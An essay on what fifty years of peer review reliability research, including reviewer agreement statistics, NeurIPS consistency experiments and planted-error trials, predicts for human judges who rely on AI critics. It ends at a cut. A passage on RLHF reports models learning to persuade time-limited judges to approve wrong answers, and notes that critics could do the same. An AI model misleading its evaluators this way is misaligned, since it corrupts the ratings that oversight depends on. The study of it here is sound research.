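# What peer review reliability studies predict about critique-assisted AI evaluation

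## Peer review, AI critics, and when a finding about one applies to the other

In peer review, specialists examine research before a journal publishes it or a conference accepts it. Funding bodies use a version of it to award grants. For about fifty years researchers have also tested peer review itself, often with disappointing results. They have sent one manuscript to several reviewers to see whether the reviewers agree, inserted errors to see who catches them, and changed the author's name to see whether the verdict changes.

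Critique-assisted evaluation is a newer practice that works much like peer review. One AI model writes criticisms of another model's output, and a person reads both and decides whether the output is good enough. There have been few trials of this practice, and the models in them go out of date within months. Peer review has a much longer record. If the two processes fail for the same reasons, that record can help predict how critique-assisted evaluation will fail. Whether they do needs to be argued, and the answer differs from one kind of failure to another.

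### From submission to decision

An author submits a paper, and a journal editor or conference area chair sends it to a few reviewers, who usually work in the same field and get little reward for reviewing. Each reviewer writes a report on the paper's strengths and weaknesses and adds a recommendation, often with a score and a statement of confidence. Many venues then let the author write a rebuttal. The editor or chair considers the reports and any rebuttal, then decides whether to accept the paper.

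In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026) describe how reviewers weigh criteria such as soundness and novelty to reach a recommendation, and how the editor weighs several recommendations to reach one decision, both without a fixed rule. They also collected ten common criteria from thirteen sets of reviewer guidelines and considered whether anyone could establish the right answer for each at the time of the decision. They rated only completeness of reporting as relatively reliable. They placed technical correctness, adequacy of methods, coverage of the literature, reproducibility and ethics in the middle, because some problems show in the manuscript and others surface years later. For novelty, significance, clarity and fit with the venue, they hold that no reliable answer exists when the editor has to decide.

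That classification rests on argument, not measurement, and parts of it are debatable. For example, a muddled paragraph is surely easier to point to than a hidden ethical lapse. Still, it is hard to dispute that reviewers spend much of their effort on questions that have no answer key.

### Output, critic, judge, verdict

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model summarises documents correctly. The model produces a summary, the *output*. A second model, the *critic*, receives the document and the summary and writes *criticisms*, each claiming that one specific thing is wrong, such as a wrong date or a failure to mention where the story takes place. A person, the *judge*, reads the summary and the criticisms, checks some or all of the criticisms against the document, and gives a *verdict*. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) describes an early trial in which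 judges with eight such criticisms per summary found 50% more flaws than judges without help.

The method assumes that judging a criticism is easier than judging the whole output. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), the technical paper on the same trial, states this assumption explicitly and gives the example of computer code, where confirming a bug that someone has pointed out takes less work than finding it. Where the assumption fails, the judge can evaluate neither the output nor the criticism.

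Developers want this help because they use human ratings to train models, evaluate finished ones, and monitor them in use. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of what they rated highly. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) notes that such methods depend on people judging outputs accurately, and that the feedback may become unreliable once models surpass the people supervising them. A rater's mistake can teach a model bad behavior, and can also help a model that already behaves badly pass its evaluation.

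People do find the rating hard. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked 475 online participants to check the factual accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini models. The participants could search the web, and on average they were right 75.1% of the time. An AI rater with a search engine was right 87.7% of the time. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, compared people with AI on reading comprehension, science questions, fact-checking and detecting deception. A majority vote of participants got 49.9% of the items right, against 68.9% for GPT-5-mini, a small model that newer ones have since overtaken. The majority vote was right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of items. These participants were not specialists, so the gap would be narrower for experts, but it would not always vanish. Recchia,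 Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *FindTheFlaws*, observe that even experts often struggle to verify an AI solution to a problem in their own field.

The roles in the two processes line up without much forcing. The model under evaluation stands where the author stands, the critic takes the reviewer's place, and the judge takes the editor's. The fit is looser in the details:

| Peer review | Critique-assisted evaluation | Where the match is loose |
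|---|---|---|
| Author | Model under evaluation | Developers can train the model on the judges' ratings |
| Reviewer | Critic | A reviewer also recommends a decision; a critic in the strict sense only criticises |
| Several reviewers | Several criticisms | All the criticisms may come from one model |
| Editor or area chair | Judge | The judge may be an online worker with a few minutes per item |
| Decision | Verdict | The verdict may become training data |

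A paper's author and its reviewers are different people with different gaps in their knowledge. But Saunders and colleagues trained a single model both to write summaries and to criticise them, so a gap in the model's knowledge could affect both tasks. Xu and colleagues raise the same worry about AI oversight in general, that the overseer may share blind spots with the system it monitors.

In a few places, AI critique is now part of peer review itself. AAAI-26, a large artificial intelligence conference, included AI-written reviews in its review process. According to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), a survey of authors, reviewers and chairs drew 5,834 responses, and respondents preferred the AI reviews to the human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy. Wang and colleagues go further and propose that an AI system write a critique without a score, while people record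 where they agree with it and what it left out. They tried this with ChatGPT-5.1 on one borderline paper, and all four human supervisors found the work easier than ordinary reviewing. The trial shows that the arrangement is feasible, but it is too small to show that it leads to better decisions.

### What there is to measure

Research on both peer review and AI critique repeatedly uses four quantities, and a toy example shows how they differ. A model has written ten summaries. Summaries 1 to 4 contain one real flaw each, and the other six have none. A critic reports one flaw in each of five summaries, and two judges, Anna and Ben, then accept or reject every summary.

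| Summary | Really flawed? | Critic reports a flaw? | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | reject | reject |
| 2 | yes | yes | reject | accept |
| 3 | yes | yes | accept | reject |
| 4 | yes | no | accept | accept |
| 5 | no | yes | reject | accept |
| 6 | no | yes | accept | reject |
| 7–10 | no | no | accept | accept |

The *detection rate* is the share of real flaws that the critic reports, which here is three out of four, or 75%. *Precision* is the share of reported flaws that are real, which is three out of five, or 60%. A critic can raise either number in a way that lowers the other. If it complained about all ten summaries, its detection rate could reach 100%, but its precision would drop to 40%.

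*Validity* is how far judgments match the true quality of the work. Anna and Ben each give the right verdict on seven summaries out of ten. *Reliability* is how far independent judgments of the same work agree with each other. Anna and Ben agree on six of the ten summaries, which is poor because two people who each rejected three at random would agree on 5.8 on average. Researchers therefore prefer statistics that subtract the agreement expected by chance.

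If Ben copies Anna's verdicts, they agree every time, but each is still right only seven times in ten. Agreement therefore cannot prove that a verdict is correct. When one judge accepts a summary and another rejects it, though, one of them is wrong, at least where a true answer exists.

The table credits a correct verdict even if the reason for it is wrong. Suppose the critic objects to a date in summary 3 that is in fact correct, and the real flaw is a wrong name two lines further down. Ben still gets credit for rejecting the summary. Counting only verdicts reached for the right reason would lower the detection rate to 50% and the precision to 40%. Recchia and colleagues point out that most research on AI oversight has scored only the verdict. They built datasets in which experts also marked where the error is or what it consists of, and one subset contains only arguments that give the right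 verdict on a computer program but misidentify what is wrong with it. The distinction matters for any forecast because a judge who is right for the wrong reason may well be wrong on the next output.

### When a finding should carry over

The inference from peer review to AI critics has four premises. The test that follows from them is based on reasoning about how the two processes work and is not an established result. The forecasts that use this test are also inferences.

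1. Studies of peer review have found some regularity, for instance that reviewers of the same paper often disagree.
2. That regularity has a cause, and the cause lies in the task, in the person who decides, or in the person who writes the criticism.
3. The same cause is at work in critique-assisted evaluation.
4. Nothing else in critique-assisted evaluation cancels the effect.

If all four premises hold, we should expect the same regularity when an AI model writes the criticisms, but only in direction. The premises give no reason to think that a 20% effect among journal reviewers will also be 20% among AI critics.

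The main difficulty is showing that a finding has the same cause in both settings. Replacing a human reviewer with a model changes the reviewer, but the work is as ambiguous as before and a person still decides. It therefore helps to identify whether the cause lies in the reviewer, the work, or the person deciding.

When a finding about peer review stems from the task itself, it should also apply to AI critics. If reviewers disagree about a paper's significance because nobody can know it yet, a critic that writes better criticisms will not settle the matter. Wang and colleagues make a related point about training, which is that AI reviewers learn from reviews that record what past reviewers thought, with all their inconsistency, and not what was true. A single model may well apply one standard more evenly than a group of people can, so disagreement could shrink without the verdicts getting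 closer to the truth, just as two reviewers would agree more if one copied the other. It is therefore safer to predict poor validity than low agreement, which is only one possible sign of it.

**When the cause lies in the human judge**, the finding should also carry over, since the judge is still human. A judge with little time will lean on the critiques, just as a busy editor leans on reviewers' reports. *Anchoring*, in which information seen first sways a judgment more than it justifies, does not depend on whether that information came from a colleague or a model. The judge may even be worse off than the editor, who knows the field and can compare reports from several people.

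A finding about peer review may not apply to AI critics if its cause lies in the human reviewer. Reviewers get tired, have their own papers to write, and get little reward for being careful. Few have been trained to review. Some want to hold back a rival, and some avoid committing themselves because they fear retaliation. A model has no career to protect and does not tire as it reviews more papers.

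The wording is "need not" rather than "will not" because the same symptom can have a different cause. A reviewer may write vague criticism for fear of offending a powerful author, while a model may do so because people rated a polite tone highly during its training. The peer review finding gives no grounds for predicting or ruling out vague criticism from the model.

Many findings have mixed causes, which makes the test harder to apply. When reviewers miss errors, for example, the cause may lie partly in the reviewers and partly in the task. Wang and colleagues say a reviewer's assessment of technical correctness depends on familiarity with the topic, expertise, effort, and the practical means to check. Effort depends on the reviewer, but the means to check depend partly on the task, because no critic can find a mistake by reading if it shows only in raw data that the author never supplied.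 The best evidence for separating such causes comes from trials that changed one of them and held the rest steady. If training or paying reviewers raised the detection rate a good deal, the problem lay with the reviewers and may not carry over to AI critics. If well-trained reviewers with ample time still miss the same errors, the task is the more likely cause. Without such a trial, a forecast about AI critics deserves less confidence.

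### Objections to the analogy

Running an AI critic ten times is easier than finding ten willing experts, but it does not remove all the old limits of peer review. Repeated runs help with mistakes that vary from one run to the next, but not with mistakes that every run shares. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study in which 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals, found an overlap of 21.0% between pairs of AI reviewers and 3.1% between pairs of human reviewers. Ten runs of a critic are therefore likely to provide fewer than ten independent opinions.

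Developers can also train and test critics on errors whose location they know. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work* (2026) presents a benchmark built from 100 *planted errors*, flaws that researchers insert deliberately to see who finds them. The AAAI-26 organisers made a similar benchmark by altering published papers, and their review system caught more of the alterations than its underlying language model did alone. This objection is correct, and the test already allows for it, because lack of training is a cause that lies in the human reviewer. But somebody has to think of an error before planting it, so this training improves a critic only on the kinds of errors people can invent, in work they understand well enough to alter convincingly. Critique-assisted evaluation is meant to help most with work that people understand less well than that.

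The more worrying objection for a forecaster is that a model has far more opportunity than an author to adapt to its judges. Authors also write to please reviewers, but they get only a handful of verdicts a year. A model in training gets verdicts on a vast number of outputs, and each round of training moves it towards whatever the raters approved. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured the result by giving people three to ten minutes to decide whether a model's answers were correct. Ordinary RLHF, which was not intended to make the models deceptive, made them better at convincing these people but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people approved wrong answers rose by 24.1% on questions about long texts and by 18.3% on programming problems.

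Peer review has no real counterpart to this pressure. The forecasts still have some use, because editors and judges share the weakness of limited time. But peer review probably understates the harm, because nobody optimises papers to exploit that weakness as thoroughly. Saunders and colleagues foresaw the problem and hoped that an equally capable critic would point out what the judge missed. Their own critics learned by imitating criticisms that people had written. If a developer instead rewarded critics for persuading judges, the critics would have the same incentive to persuade that had already spoiled the output.

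### Machine-checked proofs, where the analogy fails

Most findings about peer review do not apply to outputs with answers that a machine can check. The clearest case is formal verification, in which someone states a property of a program (the *specification*) in a mathematical language and then proves that the program has it. A small piece of software, the kernel of a proof assistant, checks every step of the proof.

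Formally verifying software used to take experts years. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced that Claude, the company's model, had proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs establish that each of 239 test programs exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion, on any input under 64 megabytes in a modelled computing environment. The kernel of Rocq, a proof assistant, checked the proofs. A few weeks later, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues at Google (2026) reported in *AlphaProof Code* about 6.5 million lines of proof for the code behind the messaging app Signal. The kernel of Lean, another proof assistant, checked them against a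 specification that people had approved.

By this test, fifty years of evidence on how often reviewers overlook mistakes predict nothing about these proofs. Whether a proof follows from its premises is unambiguous. No judge has to read 6.5 million lines, so a judge's lack of time does no harm, and a first impression cannot bias the kernel. The model's inventions are harmless too because, as the computer scientist Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction*, the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again.

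The kernel does not establish that the specification states what anyone wanted. Amster and Baker (2026), in *claimcheck*, warn that a proof of a narrower property than the one requested passes every check and is worthless. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), writing for a company that works on formal verification, give an example in *The proof is in the spec*. A model was given a deliberately false step to translate into Lean: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. (The right answer is 45, nine times five.) The model declared *x* to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible premise, so the false statement became provable, and its proof would be valid.

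Somebody therefore has to read the specification and decide whether it means what it should. That leaves much less to read. In the Signal work, about 26,000 lines of specifications and machine definitions have to be trusted, one for every 250 lines of proof. But those lines contain the ambiguous part of the job. In Amster and Baker's tool, one model translates the formal statement into plain English without seeing the original request, and a second model compares the translation with the request. If a person replaced the second model, this would be close to critique-assisted evaluation, and all the judge's weaknesses would matter again.

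Most software also lacks a specification to check it against. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with programs that break implicit rules about how they should behave. Such bugs rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. So even in programming, where checkable answers are most common, a critic often has to argue that something is wrong, and a judge has to decide whether to accept the argument.

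## How far reviewers agree, and what agreement measures

Anna and Ben, the judges in the toy example, agreed on six summaries out of ten, barely more than the 5.8 expected by chance. *Cohen's kappa* expresses this as a single number:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is the judges' agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance. For Anna and Ben, that gives (0.60 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58), or about 0.05. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means chance-level agreement, and a negative value means less agreement than chance would produce.

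Kappa suits verdicts such as accept or reject. When reviewers give scores, researchers more often use the *intraclass correlation* (ICC), which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the works:

ICC = variance between works ÷ (variance between works + all other variance)

The rest of the variance can come from many sources, such as one reviewer being stricter than another, two reviewers valuing different things, or someone reading the paper in a hurry. If differences between the works contribute one unit of variance and everything else contributes two, the ICC is 0.33.

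Neither formula includes a paper's true quality. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) imagine a conference that accepts papers based on their number of references. Two committees using that rule would always agree, even though they wouldn't be selecting papers for quality.

### Journals and funding bodies

*A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) was the first meta-analysis of agreement between journal reviewers. It combined 70 reliability figures from 48 studies, which covered 19,443 manuscripts. The mean ICC was 0.34 and the mean kappa was 0.17. Two reviewers who each reject half of the manuscripts they read would agree on 50% of them by chance, and on 58.5% with a kappa of 0.17.

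Bornmann and colleagues examined why agreement varied so much between studies. Scientific field, decade and hiding authors' names made no detectable difference, but only three of the 44 figures in the analysis came from reviews known to hide names, which is too few to settle whether doing so matters. Two other factors explained most of the variation. Larger studies found less agreement, with the expected figure falling from 0.40 for 100 manuscripts to 0.34 for 500. Studies that didn't report the reviewers' rating scale found more agreement. Both patterns suggest that the higher figures are less trustworthy, probably because small studies with disappointing results are hard to publish. The true average may well be lower than 0.34. Giving more weight to large studies produces an average of 0.23.

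Agreement is no higher among grant reviewers. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and found an ICC for a single review of between 0.18 and 0.29. Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019), in *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations*, had 412 scientists review 48 proposals to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, with about 26 reviews per proposal. Forscher and colleagues estimated that the average score of three reviewers, the normal number at NIH, has a reliability of only 0.2.

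Reviewers in that study agreed most about the investigator and least about the significance of the research. Forscher and colleagues suspect that reviewers judged investigators by counting their grants and publications. Two reviewers can easily get the same count, whether or not it is a good guide to the proposal's quality.

In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) recreated the NIH process with 25 real applications and found no agreement among reviewers. The outcome seemed to depend more on who reviewed an application than on the research it proposed. The reviewers also disagreed on how to turn strengths and weaknesses into a score. This last finding matters for AI critics because a critic gives the judge a list of weaknesses.

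Discussion increases agreement among reviewers on the same panel, but not between panels. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) reports a test of this using Krippendorff's alpha, another measure on which 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Before discussion, alpha was 0.08 among individual reviewers. Afterwards it was 0.67 within panels and −0.05 between them, so different panels agreed no more than chance would explain.

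### The NeurIPS experiments

Reviewers' scores are only one input to a committee's decision, so disagreements among reviewers might cancel out. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has tested this twice by sending the same papers to two independent committees.

In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), Cortes and Lawrence revisit the first experiment, which they ran as programme chairs in 2014. They chose about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions at random and assigned each one to two separate committees of reviewers and area chairs. Before seeing the results, Cortes predicted that the committees would disagree on 25% of the papers, and Lawrence predicted 20%. The committees disagreed on 43 (26%) of the 166 papers that completed the process.

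| | Committee 1 accepts | Committee 1 rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepts | 22 | 22 |
| Committee 2 rejects | 21 | 101 |

In the table, the committees agreed on 123 papers, or 74.1%. Committee 1 accepted 43 papers and Committee 2 accepted 44, so by chance they would both accept about 7% of papers and both reject about 54%, for a total of 61.3%. Kappa is therefore (0.741 − 0.613) ÷ (1 − 0.613), or 0.33.

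That is about twice the journal average. The result still surprised many researchers, because each committee accepted only half of the papers the other had accepted. The sample was small, and Cortes and Lawrence estimated that the true share was between 38% and a little over 60%.

The 2021 experiment was about five times larger. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* that the committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23.0%. If they had accepted papers at random at the same rate, they would have disagreed on 35.1%. Kappa is also one minus the ratio of actual to random disagreement, which here is just under 0.35. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other would have rejected 50.6%. On 24 papers, the committees were each unanimous but reached opposite decisions.

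A flaw in the experiment may have exaggerated the disagreement between the two committees. Authors received both sets of reviews, and some wrote a detailed reply only to the more favourable set. The results still closely match those of 2014, although the conference had grown more than fivefold since then.

Beygelzimer and colleagues then showed the area chairs what the other committee had written about the 203 disputed papers, and got feedback on 99 of them. In 48% of the answers, the chair called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In 45%, the chair stood by the original decision, and in only 7% did the chair think the other committee was right. These answers came from volunteers, and people tend to defend their past decisions, so the 7% is probably too low. The 48% is easier to believe. When the researchers stopped counting a split as inconsistent if a chair had marked the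 decision as one that could go either way, the rate of inconsistent decisions fell from 23% to 16%.

Some splits were more troubling because one committee had found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work, that the other had missed. A good AI critic could help here by pointing out the problem to both committees, but it could do much less for a paper that was a toss-up.

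### Choosing the best and rejecting the worst

A conference that wanted more dependable decisions might try accepting fewer papers. The 2021 data suggest that this would backfire. Beygelzimer and colleagues worked out what would have happened with stricter and looser thresholds:

| Papers accepted | Share of papers accepted | Accepted papers that the other committee would have rejected | Improvement on chance |
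|---|---|---|---|
| Only those chosen for talks ("orals" and "spotlights") | 3.1% | 88.8% | 8% |
| All but the weakest acceptances | 16.0% | 63.2% | 25% |
| Actual decisions | 22.7% | 50.6% | 35% |
| Actual decisions plus the strongest rejections | 34.4% | 42.7% | 35% |

In the strictest case, the two committees would have accepted 29 and 25 papers, with only three in common. The chairs noted in an earlier report, *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment*, that each committee had rejected outright more than half of the papers the other had picked as spotlights. Raw agreement would have hidden the problem, because both committees were rejecting nearly everything and so would have disagreed on only 48 of the 882 papers.

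At NeurIPS, a second committee would have rejected half of the accepted papers but accepted only 14.9% of the rejected ones. This difference comes from the acceptance rate. Committees that accepted 22.7% of papers at random would reverse 77% of each other's acceptances and only 23% of their rejections. Both rates were about a third lower for the real committees, so their decisions don't show that reviewers are better at recognising bad papers than the best ones.

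The effect of the stricter threshold is partly arithmetic too. Any noisy score is less reliable for identifying the top 3% than for separating the top half from the bottom half, and the same is usually true of the bottom 3%. Talks are also a special case because the chairs chose them partly for their appeal to a broad audience.

The papers' later citations are better evidence. Cortes and Lawrence counted them seven years after the 2014 conference. Among accepted papers, the correlation between reviewers' scores and citations was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Among the rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22. They conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. That conclusion is a little strong for a correlation of 0.22, and one rejected paper was cited more than all but two of the accepted papers. Citations also measure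 influence rather than soundness. The accepted papers probably had a narrower range of scores than the rejected ones, which would by itself weaken their correlation.

*Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* describes a study of 130,000 NIH grants in which grants with better review scores tended to produce more citations and patents. A reanalysis found that the scores were informative only for the top 2%. Between the top 2% and the top 20%, where the funding cutoff usually lies, scores barely predicted later success. Reviewers may therefore recognise an outstanding proposal, or perhaps just a famous applicant, but be unable to rank the very good ones.

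### When kappa makes agreement look bad

Some researchers think low kappas make peer review look worse than it is. Baethge, Franklin and Mertens (2013), in *Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal*, compared 529 pairs of recommendations on 206 manuscripts at *Deutsches Ärzteblatt International*, a German medical journal. With "accept after revision" counted as acceptance, the reviewers agreed in 74.3% of the pairs, nearly the same share as the 2014 NeurIPS committees, but kappa was only 0.16.

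The reason is that these reviewers recommended acceptance about 81% of the time. Two people who say yes that often will agree in about 70% of cases by chance, which leaves little room to do better. This is the *kappa paradox*: when one verdict dominates, kappa can be low even though raters agree on almost everything. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017) gives an extreme example, in which three people classified 57 clinical trials by whether the researchers had randomised individuals or whole communities. Almost all the trials had randomised individuals, so kappa was only 0.04 even though observed agreement was 84%.

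Both groups of researchers prefer a statistic called AC1, proposed by Kilem Gwet. It uses the same formula as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. With two possible verdicts, chance agreement is 2 × *p* × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the overall share of rejections, so it can't exceed 0.5. At the German journal, *p* was 0.187, so chance agreement was 0.304. AC1 is then (0.743 − 0.304) ÷ (1 − 0.304), or 0.63, so agreement that looked poor under kappa looks substantial under AC1.

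However, AC1 can be well above zero even when reviewers agree only by chance. If the German reviewers had each rejected 18.7% of the manuscripts at random, without reading them, they would still have agreed about 70% of the time, and their AC1 would have been 0.56. The real reviewers' AC1 of 0.63 is hardly better. Zec and colleagues suggest that it may always be appropriate to use AC1, but that would be a mistake for anyone who wants to know whether reviewers can tell one paper from another, which kappa measures better. An editor who wants to know how often a second opinion will match the first needs only the raw percentage.

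Baethge and colleagues also report 84% agreement on acceptance and 31% on rejection. The base rate again explains why this looks like the reverse of the NeurIPS pattern. Reviewers accepting papers at random, at the same overall rate, would have scored about 81% and 19%. In both cases, the real reviewers' agreement was roughly 16% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. With only two verdicts, that proportion is always the same for both, so a single accept-or-reject threshold can never show whether people are better at recognising good work or bad.

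AI evaluation will have the same problem. If a model is good, most of its outputs pass, and two judges can agree on 90% of them while having little idea which ones are flawed. Raw agreement is hard to interpret without knowing the share of outputs each judge rejected.

### When the works are too much alike

The ICC has a related weakness. It measures the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between works, so the same reviewers will have a lower ICC if the works are of similar quality. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021) showed this in *When zero may not be zero*, using 2,076 NIH applications that ranged from very weak to excellent. The ICC of a single review was 0.34 for the whole set, but the estimate dropped to zero when they kept only the best-scoring two thirds.

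Pier and colleagues found no agreement among reviewers of 25 NIH applications, but all 25 had won funding, which placed them in roughly the top 18%. A lack of agreement within that group does not show that NIH review as a whole is arbitrary, although other researchers have cited the study as if it did.

The criticism is right, but it is of limited help to funders. They can easily tell an excellent proposal from a hopeless one, but their funding decisions depend on choosing among good proposals, and reviewers don't agree on those. Erosheva and colleagues reply that NIH asks reviewers to rate each application on a scale meant for all conceivable applications, and that reviewers might do better if asked to compare the good ones directly. That is plausible, and a trial could test it.

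Their data also provide some support for the idea that reviewers distinguish bad work from very bad work more easily than good from very good. Agreement rose above zero once the set included about the lowest-ranked 45% of applications, but starting from the top of the ranking, the set had to include about 70%.

A restricted range of scores can make reviewers look both consistent and unreliable. Among the four Norwegian funders, reviewers for the Foundation Dam agreed most closely, with an average deviation of 0.54 points on a seven-point scale. They also had the lowest ICC, 0.18, because the applications' scores were so similar. A similar effect may explain an apparent exception to the general finding. Pina, Hren and Marušić (2015), in *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, report very high agreement among reviewers for a European funding scheme and suggest that the high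 quality of the proposals may be part of the reason.

### Disagreement that does some good

If an editor picks a statistician and a clinician to review the same medical paper, the two ought to notice different things. Carole Lee, a philosopher of science who co-wrote *When zero may not be zero*, has argued that editors may accept lower agreement in return for better decisions. Bornmann and colleagues quote John Bailar's more provocative view that too much agreement means the editor chose reviewers who were too similar.

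Cortes and Lawrence also argue that, since every committee makes mistakes, it may be better if different committees make different ones. An unusual paper that one committee misunderstands then still has a chance with another, which it wouldn't have if they all shared the same prejudice. This applies even more to AI evaluation, because a developer may use the same judges, instructions and critic for thousands of outputs.

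But disagreement doesn't help when one committee finds an incorrect proof that the other overlooks. Different views also help only if somebody combines them, as an editor can by weighing two conflicting reports. If each AI output goes to a single judge, there is no opposing view to weigh, and the verdict depends on which judge got it. Averaging over several raters makes scores more reliable, but it costs more.

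### What to expect from judges with AI critics

Whether these findings apply to AI evaluation depends on why reviewers disagree. The main reason is not that some reviewers are stricter than others, which would be easy to correct. In the Norwegian data, stable differences between reviewers accounted for only 3.1% of the variation in disagreement. Hesselberg and colleagues calculate that removing all differences in strictness would reduce disagreement by about 1.5%. Most of the disagreement came from how particular reviewers judged particular applications.

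More expertise does not remove disagreement either. Hesselberg and colleagues expected specialists to agree more than general panel members but found about 15% more disagreement among the specialists, who may have had more difficult applications. At NeurIPS, co-authors who ranked their joint papers disagreed about a third of the time over which was better, although they are very unlikely to have misunderstood their own work.

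Much of the disagreement therefore seems to come from the task itself. "Overall quality" combines rigour, originality, importance and clarity, and nobody has set how much each should count. People who judge an AI-written report or business plan face the same difficulty. Judges will therefore probably keep disagreeing about the overall quality of AI outputs even when they have a good critic, though this is an inference from these studies. The critic can point out a flaw that one judge would have missed, which should remove some disagreement, but it cannot tell the judges how much the flaw matters, a difficulty that the reviewers studied by Pier and colleagues also had.

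Agreement may still rise only because the judges read the same criticisms, which makes them no longer independent, much like members of the same NIH panel. The panels described by Carnes and Pier suggest a way to check for this. Researchers could give one group of judges criticisms from one critic and a second group criticisms from another. If agreement rises within each group but not between them, the critics have made the judges' verdicts more alike without making them more accurate.

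Judges should also be more consistent at rejecting bad outputs than at choosing the best one. This prediction is less certain because it relies on the NeurIPS citation counts and the analysis of weak and strong NIH applications, neither of which is conclusive. If it holds, critique-assisted evaluation will be more useful for catching failures than for deciding which of two strong models is better. The ICC should also fall as models improve, even if judges are as careful as before, because quality varies less when nearly all outputs are good.

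Agreement should be higher on narrow questions of fact. Ratings of trials reported by Zec and colleagues offer some support. Three raters scored each trial on a short checklist, with items such as whether it was double-blind, and then sorted the trials into good and poor. Kappa was 0.74, far higher than in any of the journal studies. But a narrow question can still lack a clear standard. In 2021, NeurIPS reviewers had to say whether each paper needed an ethics review. One committee flagged 23 of the duplicated papers and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were flagged by both. Beygelzimer and colleagues report that reviewers were unsure what to flag. So the forecast of higher agreement applies only where judges know what counts as an error and can check for it.

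### Experts rating the work of AI models

OpenAI's GDPval (2025) tests AI models on realistic tasks from 44 occupations, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Experienced professionals compared work by AI models with work by other professionals, without knowing which was which, and either said which they preferred or declared a tie. Two experts who compared the same pieces agreed 71% of the time. If we ignore ties and assume that either side was equally likely to win, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is roughly 0.42.

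A kappa of around 0.4 is somewhat higher than at NeurIPS and more than double the average for journals. The comparison is loose, because choosing between two pieces of work side by side is a different task from accepting or rejecting one. The result still fits the forecast about overall quality, since specialists judging work from their own occupation disagreed on nearly three comparisons in ten. OpenAI also built an automated grader, which agreed with the experts 66% of the time, only slightly less often than the experts agreed with each other.

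GDPval does not show how AI-written criticisms would affect experts' judgments, since its experts had none to read. An overall agreement rate also cannot show whether people agree more easily on bad outputs than on good ones. Testing that would require outputs of every quality, with agreement measured separately for the worst and the best. The models in the 2025 study, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, are also well behind today's. Newer models probably produce fewer obviously bad outputs, which would leave experts with more close comparisons, where people tend to disagree.

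Judges have found factual questions harder than the forecast might suggest. The online fact-checkers in the study by Jain and colleagues were right only about three times in four. If each sentence were either true or false, all were equally hard, and people made their mistakes independently, two participants would agree on only about 63% of the sentences. In practice, some sentences are easier than others, which raises agreement. But the calculation shows that judges who often make mistakes can disagree even when a question has a clear answer.

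Critics can help judges most on questions of fact, for example by pointing to the sentence in a source that proves a date wrong. They can't settle how much originality is worth. If critics help, agreement between judges who read critiques from different critics should therefore rise much more on questions of fact than on overall quality.

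## How many planted errors human reviewers find

Two judges can agree that an output is sound when both have missed the same mistake. To measure how much reviewers miss, researchers plant errors in a real or invented paper and count how many each review mentions. This gives a detection rate, which they can't calculate for an ordinary submission because they don't know how many errors it contains.

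The method does not measure precision, because a complaint that matches none of the planted errors may still correctly identify a fault in the original paper.

Human reviewers caught between a quarter and a third of the planted errors in controlled trials, according to the summary in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026).

### The trial at the BMJ

The largest of these trials took place at the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. Schroter, Black and colleagues designed it to test whether short courses improve reviewing, and concluded in *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004) that the courses help only slightly. Their 2008 paper, *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, analysed which errors the reviewers had caught.

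The researchers started with three published reports of randomised controlled trials, which assign participants to treatments by chance. They removed the authors' names, changed the titles, and inserted nine major and five minor errors of method into each report. The trials covered topics common to every branch of medicine, such as medical records, so reviewers could follow them whatever their specialty. The 607 reviewers knew that the papers were part of a study. They received the papers one at a time, four to six months apart, with the journal's usual guidance and three weeks to write each review.

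Two researchers independently counted the major errors that each review mentioned, and their counts agreed closely (intraclass correlation 0.91).

| Paper | Major errors found, out of nine | Share found |
|---|---|---|
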